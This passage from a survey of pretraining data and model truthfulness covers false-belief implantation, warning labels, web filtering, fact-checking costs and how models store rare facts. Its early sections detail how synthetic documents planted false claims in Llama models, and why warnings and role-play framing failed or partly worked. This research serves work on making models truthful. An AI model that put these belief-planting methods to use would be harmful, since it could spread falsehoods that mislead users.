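Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones, and after correction the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons. In the game, however, they chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% they would get by chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. These falsehoods were unusually confusing because the countries had exchanged capitals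 in a circle. When the researchers instead added false statements beside the true ones, corrected models still scored 82.7%, down from 88.8%. Web text is more like the second case because it contains true accounts of most facts alongside the false ones, so the near-total failure is probably not typical.

### How deeply a model can take in a false claim

Richer documents have a stronger effect than those in the game, where false documents seemed to change sentences more than beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents written by another language model, all supporting one false claim, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers say a model "believes" a claim when its answers agree with it, and this section does the same. For truthfulness,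 what matters is the false answer, whatever produces it.

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims of varying plausibility. One was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, another was that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air, and an absurd one was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested claims like this with practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and with rough estimates several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

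The models generally used the false information in these tasks, except for the most absurd claims. They also stood by it when the researchers told them they had been fine-tuned on something false, and when a second model argued against them over four turns. They applied absurd claims inconsistently. For example, a model would use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem but correctly reject it when asked to find the errors in a text.

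With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of document barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly increased the use of the claim in answers to indirect ones. This fits Tian and Rizoiu's results, in which a few repeated sentence patterns produced near-perfect direct answers but had little other effect. It also suggests that a myth found in novels, recipes, forums and newspapers does more harm than one found on the same number of pages of a single kind.

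Signs of credibility had little effect on belief. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous or invented ones, or removed them, belief stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened it somewhat. Li and colleagues' models gave more weight to newspapers than to novels, but in that study the two sources contradicted each other. In Slocum and colleagues' study, all the false documents agreed, so the model had no conflicting account among them.

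### Keeping false text and marking it

A developer who deletes a false page also deletes whatever else was on it. If adding a warning to the page worked as well as deleting it, the developer could use the warning without losing coverage. Learning theory offers some support for this approach, since a learner given labelled falsehoods can achieve both accuracy and breadth. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models even developed an internal signal for truth only when their training data included some false text.

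Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *Negation Neglect*. Before training, their model accepted the fabricated claims 2.5% of the time. This rose to 88.6% after training on documents that flagged the claims as false, and to 92.4% after training on documents without flags. The warnings prevented about 4% of the increase that occurred without them.

The model could interpret the warnings, since it rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. But it did not apply the warnings to what it learned from the documents in training.

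Slocum and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier, except that warnings clearly reduced belief in absurd claims. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of exactly which statements were false. They also tried a notice saying that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan". None of these made much difference to belief in plausible claims. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily spotted the notice and said no.

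One likely reason models learn false claims despite warnings is that the training loss covers every token, including those that spell out the claim after the warning, often for hundreds of words. Training makes each of these tokens more probable. A model could learn only that such text follows a warning, but nothing in these training sets penalises it for learning the claim in general.

A detail of Slocum and colleagues' method supports this. They normally put a neutral marker at the top of each document and excluded the marker from the loss. This taught the model to bring up the false claim less often in unrelated conversations, but the model still believed the claim as firmly as before.

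Mayne and colleagues got better results when the negation was inside the sentence. A model trained on "Coughing does not stop a heart attack" learns to reproduce a true sentence, whereas a warning followed by "Coughing stops a heart attack" still gives it a false sentence to learn. Developers could therefore have false claims rewritten as denials instead of attaching labels to pages.

Role-play also had limited success. Slocum and colleagues turned the documents into conversations that each began by telling the model to pretend the false facts were true. The model trained on these conversations did not believe the claims once the instruction was removed. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents protected the model only partly. The researchers suggest that the model associated the false statements with a role, which left its normal answers unchanged. The result shows that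 a model can train on false text without adopting it, though it is hard to see how a developer could convert millions of web pages into such conversations.

Models may also need more practice with a marker than these experiments gave them. Slocum and colleagues usually implanted one claim at a time, so the model had only one example from which to learn what a warning meant. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept statements that appear in a special tag. On facts outside the training set, belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Evidently, a model can learn a tag's general meaning from many different examples. But that tag meant "treat this as true", and a tag meaning "this is false" would need to be tested separately.

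### Whether fine-tuning is a fair stand-in for pretraining

The experiments with warnings all started from models that had already been trained. Alber et al. and Graf et al. added false text during pretraining, but without warnings. So the case against marking false text depends on whether warnings affect a model the same way in fine-tuning as they would in pretraining, where they would appear among billions of web pages.

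Results from fine-tuning on a single false claim may not carry over to normal pretraining, because the fine-tuning is extremely concentrated. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens per claim and found that belief usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to emerge. Few obscure falsehoods have that many pages devoted to them. Without precautions, the fine-tuning also left models preoccupied with the claim, which normal pretraining would be unlikely to do. A model trained on a false claim about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug in a general answer about health policy. When asked about any surprising beliefs they held, models often named the implanted one. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

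The synthetic documents also differ from real debunking. They had a warning at the top and then argued for the falsehood at length, so they more closely resemble a conspiracy theorist's essay with a fact-checker's label above it. A web page about cracking knuckles typically denies that it causes arthritis, explains where the noise comes from, and may cite a study. The denial is in the sentences themselves, which worked better for Mayne and colleagues, and the page also provides a true account to learn instead.

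Models learn that many popular myths are false. Web pages often repeat a myth in order to refute it, and if models ignored every negation in pretraining, they would learn those myths as true. But capable models now score well on TruthfulQA, and Amin's larger base models improved on it without fine-tuning.

The absurd claims in Slocum and colleagues' study may be the closest parallel to these well-known myths. The model's pretraining data already contains a lot of text that contradicts an inverse cube law, so a warning helps because it agrees with the rest of what the model has learned. But contrary text is not always enough. The claim about Dustin Johnson contradicted news reports in the pretraining data, and warnings hardly weakened belief in claims of that kind. The deciding factor seems to be how strongly the model already favours the truth. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the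 original model gave to the false version predicted fairly well how firmly the fine-tuned model would believe it.

On this evidence, warnings work best on famous myths, which the rest of the corpus already contradicts. Pages that refute such a myth in their own sentences are worth keeping. For an obscure false claim that little else in the corpus contradicts, a label at the top of the page looks like weak protection, and it would be safer to delete the claim or rewrite it as a denial. Labeling doesn't reduce the work of checking, since someone must first establish that the claim is false. Pretraining two models on the same web text, with falsehoods flagged in one copy and deleted from the other, would settle much of the doubt about fine-tuning.

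## What filtering web text does to accuracy and coverage

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before pretraining, but almost none of this filtering involves checking facts, so any gain in accuracy is a by-product. They remove pages that are in the wrong language, repetitive or badly written, and favour pages that resemble good reference text.

### From a web crawl to a corpus

Training text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a project for comparing ways of selecting training text, offers a pool of 240 trillion tokens from this archive and a widely used method of filtering it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the steps of this method to a random sample of the pool and measured how much text remained. The first three filters in the table each act alone on the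 whole sample.

| Filter | What it does | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Keeps pages that a small classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Drops pages with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Requires at least two uses of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Combines these three with similar rules | 13% |
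| Full DCLM method | Also removes duplicate pages and applies a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Applied to Common Crawl itself, the full method leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens.

The largest loss of coverage comes from the language rule, which removes any fact recorded only in other languages. Removing duplicates changes how often a claim appears, whether or not the claim is true. It may reduce a false news story copied word for word on a hundred sites to one page, but it leaves every page of a myth that a hundred people tell in their own words.

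### What a quality score measures

The last step looks most like a test of truth. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025; first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) describes how it works. Developers choose a small reference set of good text. Meta's LLaMA used Wikipedia, and DCLM used answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, plus answers written by language models. Developers then train a classifier to tell the reference set from ordinary web pages, score every page with it, and keep the highest-scoring share.

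An ideal classifier of this kind gives page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of such a page in the reference set and in the crawl. Suppose step-by-step science explanations make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl. Their score is 2/2.1, or 0.95. If personal anecdotes make up 10% of both, they score only 0.5, although they are five times as common in the reference set. The filter picks out what is distinctive about the reference set, which is mostly its style and subjects. A page that gives the wrong date for a battle will score about the same as an otherwise identical page with the right one.

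For FineWeb-Edu, another popular corpus, a large language model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller classifier learns to imitate the scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the large model's instructions, which award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and suitability for young pupils. Accuracy is not among the criteria, though the model may mark down errors it detects.

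To test how much style matters, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers from Nvidia showed larger rises. At the usual cut-off of 3, between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages passed after scoring 2 or less in their original form. A chatty review of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite changed the writer to "a user" and added a heading. Part of the error comes from the large model. On 100 pages that the researchers chose because rewriting had changed their scores most, human annotators following the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the model did.

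The scores also vary by subject. Science pages rank among the highest of 26 subject areas, so a fixed cut-off leaves some subjects much better represented than others. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that quality classifiers may also remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language. This can reduce coverage, because people who write that way presumably know things that encyclopedias leave out.

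Text that resembles an encyclopedia is still more likely to be accurate, since encyclopedias are more reliable than the average web page. But even the reference text contains errors. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. If these facts contradict each other in pairs, at least one in each pair is wrong, so about 1.7% of Wikipedia's facts would be false, not counting errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

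### Why filtered text raises test scores

Models trained on filtered text do better on standard tests, but experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that better facts are not the reason. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective subsets of a web corpus and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but for most reference sets, the models' loss on the reference text first fell and then rose. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

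This happens because of how the score is calculated. The classifier gives low scores to pages that look like ordinary web text, even though some of the reference text looks like that too. Nait Saada and colleagues split one reference set into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, models predicted the highest-scoring part steadily better and the lowest-scoring part much worse. The filtered corpus therefore covers only some of the reference set, and the text it covers happens to resemble the tests.

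They also tried a stricter definition of quality. If one set of text is cleaner than another, training on the clean set should give a lower loss on the dirty set than training on the dirty set itself, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked text with a quality classifier. They conclude that the classifier measures something close to similarity of style or subject, and that it is mainly useful for removing bad text in bulk.

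A second round of filtering has had mixed results. In one experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues, it raised ARC-Easy accuracy from 50.1% to 53.8%. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) selected training data from an Nvidia corpus that was already heavily filtered. Selecting with the DCLM classifier gave a higher loss than selecting at random at all five model sizes. The test text came from the same corpus, which favours random selection, but the largest model's average score on 22 other tasks was also lower with the classifier (24.7 out of 100) than with random selection (26.1).

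### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers with enough computing power need to filter at all. They took 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, made the five filtered versions listed in the table above, and trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped. The unfiltered text was the worst choice with little computation, but for models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions.

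Scarcity explains much of this result. The full DCLM method leaves only about 14 million tokens of such a small sample, and a large model soon learns all it can from them. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM tokens, and a large enough model trained for long enough still did better on unfiltered text. Developers also face scarcity, because the 3.8 trillion tokens that DCLM leaves are fewer than the standard rule of thumb recommends for a trillion-parameter model.

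Larger pools took more training to show the same effect. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the unfiltered text to beat the RefinedWeb version when the pool had 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project from such figures that training on all 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite, and the projection extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, so for now the experiment is better evidence of what filters discard than of what developers should do.

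Adding junk text on purpose also did little harm to large models. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the normal text. At 330 million parameters, models trained with any but the largest amount of shuffled text reached a lower loss than models trained without any. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France", so a model can learn that the two words are related. The harm was confined to the opening tokens of a document, where there is too little context to distinguish normal text from shuffled text.

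That detail limits what the result implies about false text. Junk does little harm to a large model because it looks different from normal prose, so the model can learn one set of predictions for shuffled text and another for normal prose. In a small mathematical model of this by Mohri and colleagues, enough capacity removes all interference between tasks, provided their inputs don't overlap. But "The capital of France is" is the same input whether the page continues with Paris or Copenhagen. They expect enough pages with Copenhagen to teach a model the wrong capital, and they warn that non-factual text that looks just like good text could do harm.

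Their main measure, average loss on three collections of web and synthetic text, would not detect that harm. They also report some noisier results on tests of common sense and school science. A more truthful model can even have higher loss on web text that contains falsehoods, as in the 80/20 example in the first section.

### How often web pages contradict the right answer

Mohri and colleagues checked on a small scale how much false text Common Crawl contains. For questions in four subjects from the MMLU test, they searched for pages with matching keywords and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the right answer, refuted it or did neither. The last column shows the supporting pages as a share of all pages that either supported or refuted the right answer.

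| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 94% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 94% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 92% |

Supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. This is evidence that the truth rate on academic matters is high even in unfiltered text, but the choice of questions makes the web look more accurate than it is overall. The researchers looked for subjects with rare keywords, such as medical genetics, which few people write about without some training. The ratio is probably lower for home remedies or superstitions about broken mirrors.

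An appendix to the same paper gives a formula for when a filter helps. It treats a large model as taking a weighted vote among training examples that resemble the question. Let p be the weighted share of those examples that give the right answer. Let r be the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right examples that it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss on the right answer by

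−ln(p + (1 − p)r).

The filter improves accuracy when r is below 1, has no effect when r is 1, and reduces accuracy when r is above 1. The table shows some illustrative cases.

| Truth rate before | Wrong examples kept | Right examples kept | Truth rate after | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 5% | 95% | 99.6% | 0.07 |
| 93% | 10% | 10% | 93% | 0 |
| 93% | 20% | 10% | 87% | −0.07 |
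| 40% | 5% | 95% | 93% | 0.84 |

In the second row, the filter selects purely by style in a subject where style is unrelated to truth. The third row could arise where the false accounts are better written, such as when companies promote a useless supplement in polished articles and doctors debunk it in hurried forum posts. The last row shows where a real check of facts would be useful. The benefit is twelve times that in the first row, because most of the text was wrong to begin with.

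### Removing a subject from the corpus

Filters are much better at controlling what a model knows about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list 6,178 technical terms from relevant scientific papers, and removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter second stage that used more specialised text. In a less strict version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the second stage and kept those that looked harmless. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

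| Test | No filter | Term list in both stages | Classifier review in second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge | 39.7% | 29.9% | 30.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| MMLU (one of the four) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the target questions, so the filter removed about two thirds of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy. General ability scores fell by half a point on average. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points, but some MMLU questions are about biology. The higher average in the last column comes mostly from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, and may well be due to chance.

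The models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues wanted this result because it makes the model harder to misuse. But if a developer deletes true text by mistake, a little fine-tuning may not bring the knowledge back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), however, reports that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could restore removed material fairly efficiently. The filtered models could also answer questions on the missing subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

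Larger models seem to lose more from the gaps that filtering leaves. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Because junk text also harms larger models less, the case for strict filtering weakens as models grow.

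O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model because precise facts come from a small part of the corpus. Filters for toxic text have had less success in changing behaviour, perhaps because a model can learn to be rude without seeing any particular document. By the same reasoning, removing every page that states an obscure false claim should keep a model from learning that claim.

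Filtering documents for truth is harder than filtering them by topic. A list of terms can identify documents about viruses because other documents rarely use those terms, but true and false documents about vaccines use the same vocabulary. To separate them, a filter has to evaluate each document's claims.

Even filtering by subject, the easier task, removed many harmless documents. On a test set in which about 36% of documents were on the target subject, the term list caught 98% of them, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. Such documents are much rarer in a web corpus, so that proportion must be lower still there. When O'Brien and colleagues removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also rated more likely than not to be on the subject, the share removed from the main stage fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. By that standard, almost nine tenths of what the term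 list removed was harmless.

### What a truth filter would discard

The same problem would affect a filter for truth, because most claims are true. Suppose that 2% of the claims in a corpus are false, and that a checker judges both true and false claims correctly 95% of the time. For every 1,000 claims, the results are as follows.

| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
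| Removed | 49 | 19 | 68 |
| Kept | 931 | 1 | 932 |

Filtering raises the truth rate from 98% to 99.9%, but 49 of the 68 discarded claims, or 72%, are true. A checker that is equally accurate on true and false claims discards more true claims than false ones whenever its accuracy is below the corpus's truth rate, here 98%. In a subject where 40% of claims are false, the same checker would remove 380 false claims and only 30 true ones, so it makes sense to check the subjects with the highest share of false claims first.

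Deleting whole pages instead of single sentences would make the losses far greater. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per document. At one claim per 20 tokens, the average document makes 50 claims. If 2% of claims were false and spread evenly, a perfect checker that deleted every page containing a false claim would keep only 36% of pages (0.98⁵⁰). A checker that is right 95% of the time would keep 3%. These figures are too low because false claims cluster on bad pages, but they still give a strong reason to delete sentences instead of pages.

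An accuracy of 95% may be optimistic. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Japanese news text, giving it six examples and no access to outside sources. The model found 46% of the sentences with factual errors, and 42% of the sentences it flagged contained one. A newer model with a search engine would probably do better.

The checker's mistakes would also be systematic. A language model that learned a myth from the web is likely to mark it as true, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that such shared errors are the most important to remove. The checker may also reject true claims that were absent from its training data, so filtering would disproportionately remove rare facts.

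### The cost of checking a corpus

At one claim per 20 tokens, DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens contain 190 billion claims. On the assumptions above, 3.8 billion of them are false. The checker would remove 3.6 billion of the false claims and miss 190 million, and it would also remove 9.3 billion true claims. At a minute per claim, checking them all by hand would take about 1.6 million people a year of full-time work.

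Computers can already sort text on this scale by topic. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, a model with half a billion parameters labelled all 24 trillion tokens by subject, page type and quality in about 90,000 GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs and added 0.83% to the compute used for training, mainly because simple word matching cleared more than nine tenths of the documents.

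Checking facts would take a far more capable model, and it would have to read the whole corpus. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes roughly six, so a checker as large as the new model would add about a third to the computation needed for training if it read the corpus only once. If it also needed 1,000 tokens of evidence and reasoning for each claim, the 190 billion claims would require 190 trillion tokens, or 50 times the corpus, and the check would use about 17 times as much computation as the training. Developers could reduce this by checking repeated claims only once, or by concentrating on subjects such as health.

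### Attempts to judge facts during pretraining

Meng and colleagues tried a limited version of such a check. For part of a corpus of 553 million documents, they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash count the reasoning steps, the invalid reasoning steps, and the incorrect factual claims in each document. An AI agent then wrote selection rules, trained a small model on the text selected by each rule, and revised the rules based on the results.

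The counts helped very little. With random selection, the small model's loss was 0.9518 bits per byte of text. The best rule based on the three counts lowered it to 0.9502, an improvement of less than 0.2%. Rules based only on document length and variety of wording reached 0.9504. The counts gave the best result of any group of features, so Meng and colleagues see promise in them, but the differences are tiny, and the experiment doesn't separate factual errors from the two measures of reasoning. They also call the cost of annotation non-trivial.

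The experiment does not show whether fewer false claims in the corpus make a model more truthful. The agent selected rules by their loss on text from the same corpus, errors included, and the researchers did not test the resulting models for truthfulness.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a way to use a model's judgement without deleting any text. During pretraining, the new model sees the beginning of a passage, and an existing chatbot compares several possible continuations for quality, safety and factuality. The chatbot can also rewrite the original continuation to give the new model a better example. A continuation therefore no longer scores well merely because it matches the web page. The new model also learns what counts as factual partly from the chatbot, including any myths that the chatbot still rates as factual.

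## Rare facts, model capacity and small curated corpora

Checking a whole web corpus is expensive, so a developer might instead train only on a small core of text that people have already verified, such as encyclopedias and textbooks. Some facts would then be missing from the training data, and many others would appear in far fewer documents. This reduced repetition matters because models seldom learn a fact from a single mention.

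### How often a model must see a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to identify the people, places and things named in each document across 2.1 terabytes of training text. They counted a document as relevant to a trivia question if it named both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

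The counts are generous. When the researchers read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since human annotators who could read the background text did best on them. To test directly whether accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues took 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every relevant document from a web corpus, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but only a little on the others, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, although they targeted only a few hundred questions.

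Newer tests find the same relation and add the effect of model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. An automatic system checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference and gave a score between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, the researchers fitted

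quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. These two quantities explain 60% of the variation in scores, and 74% to 94% within a single family of models. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in most families.

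The number of publications is a stand-in for how often a model saw the facts, and a large topic also has more famous works to choose from. Still, the result fits Kalai and Vempala's suspicion that limited capacity, rather than the monofact rate, causes made-up references.

Models need much less capacity to learn frequent facts than rare ones. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a model with 209 million parameters reached 83.4% accuracy on facts that appeared at least 1,000 times in its training data, but 26.2% on rarer ones. Larger models did better mainly on the rarer facts.

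Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, avoiding any whose answers a model could deduce. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Part of this fit comes from the question selection, since Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. In the hardest tiers, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

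The subjects a model covers poorly depend on which sources developers already favour. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested facts for which sources report two different answers. Models recalled both answers in 38.7% of cases about people, organisations and events, but in only 6.2% of cases about consumer products. The paper suggests that this gap is partly due to repeated sampling of Wikipedia during pretraining. A corpus built around Wikipedia would presumably widen it.

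### How many facts fit

Repetition can make up for lost documents if the model has enough capacity to store the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity using invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, home town, university, subject, employer and place of work. They expressed the biographies' content in bits. A detail with M equally likely values takes log₂ M bits to record, so one of 100 subjects takes 6.6 bits. The table shows the calculation for their largest set, which covers 20 million people.

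| Detail | Equally likely values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Name (one possible name in eight is in use) | 8 | 3.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

The total is about 50 bits per person. The place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, a model with a billion parameters could therefore hold 2 billion bits, or 40 million facts of 50 bits each, where a "fact" is a whole short biography. With 100 exposures, it could hold 20 million.

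Reaching the higher figure takes a lot of text. At about 70 tokens per biography, 40 million biographies seen 1,000 times each come to 2.8 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the DCLM filter keeps from Common Crawl. Most models will therefore run short of exposures to rare facts before they run out of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, so a verified core of that kind would fit easily in a large model today.

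Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but they measure a different quantity. They trained models on random strings of tokens and calculated how many fewer bits it takes to encode those strings with the model than without it. This measure counts everything a model retains about an exact sequence, including partial knowledge. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, it has stored 6.6 bits about that token but will still usually get it wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is the better guide to what a user could get out of a model, because it covers facts expressed in English prose, which a model can later give in answer to a question.

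Two papers from 2026 revise the estimate in opposite directions. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments trained models too briefly and tuned them too little. They showed tiny models each fact up to 40,000 times and found that a model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This result leaves out the model's table of names, which holds one such list for every name and grows with the dataset, because they count it separately. Their largest set had 49,920 facts, and no developer could show a model every rare fact 40,000 times.

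*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count suggests, because grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge take up most of it. If so, 40 million facts is far too high an estimate for a general-purpose model with a billion parameters. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from models that learned almost nothing but biographies.

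### Rare text that crowds out the rest

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when useful facts make up a small part of the corpus, as they do in practice. They drew one eighth of the training tokens from biographies that each appeared 100 times, and the rest from "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20, although the model saw every useful fact as often as before. More exposures to the useful facts recovered most of the loss. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the reduction was threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000.

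The junk consisted of rare facts, not falsehoods, in the same form as the useful ones. Training pushed the model to learn them, but they were repeated too rarely for it to succeed. When the researchers filled the same seven eighths with many variations of text about just 1,000 people, there was no loss.

This finding strengthens the case for a small corpus, but the "junk" in the experiment consists of facts that appear once or twice on the web, and deleting them reduces coverage. The loss may be smaller than the number of deleted facts suggests, because a model learns little from such text anyway. A larger model, or one trained on more text about the same people, might have learned some of those facts.

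*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that a model memorises fewer facts than it has room for whenever the training data contains more information than fits, and that the shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare. The paper's method uses the training loss to choose which examples to drop, so that fewer facts remain and they appear about equally often. Trained from scratch on a selection from Wikipedia, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about named entities as the same model did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

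Restricting the data can increase the total number of facts that a small model knows, even though it doesn't learn the dropped facts. This selection is not based on whether the facts are true. If a developer dropped unverified facts instead, the model might likewise learn more of the remaining ones, but only if it were too small to learn everything in its data. The same deletions would help a large model much less.

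### Naming the source

Allen-Zhu and Li kept the junk and avoided most of the harm by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia article. The loss of capacity at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. The model learned that the token marked quality without being told, because facts after the token recurred in training and others did not.

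However, this mechanism does not favour truth, since a site that repeatedly published the same falsehoods would get the same priority. That also explains why labels can work here when warnings failed in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. A source label influences what a model learns, whereas a warning is meant to stop it from learning the text that follows.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels in realistic conditions. They put each page's web domain above its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so the model would also work without labels. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of one trained on 50% more text.

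| Training of the 1.6-billion-parameter model | Average of ten tests | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.1 | 37.8 |
| Extra quality filtering, 160 billion tokens | 56.0 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| Source labels, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 | 36.3 | 38.5 |

The MMLU score for academic knowledge hardly changed, so there is no clear counterpart here to the twentyfold effect in the biographies. The gain on TruthfulQA is larger but comes from a single training run. *KoCo* (2026) labels each document with its place in a wider scheme of sources and kinds of knowledge. It also reports a significant improvement on TruthfulQA when the label indicates a reliable source.

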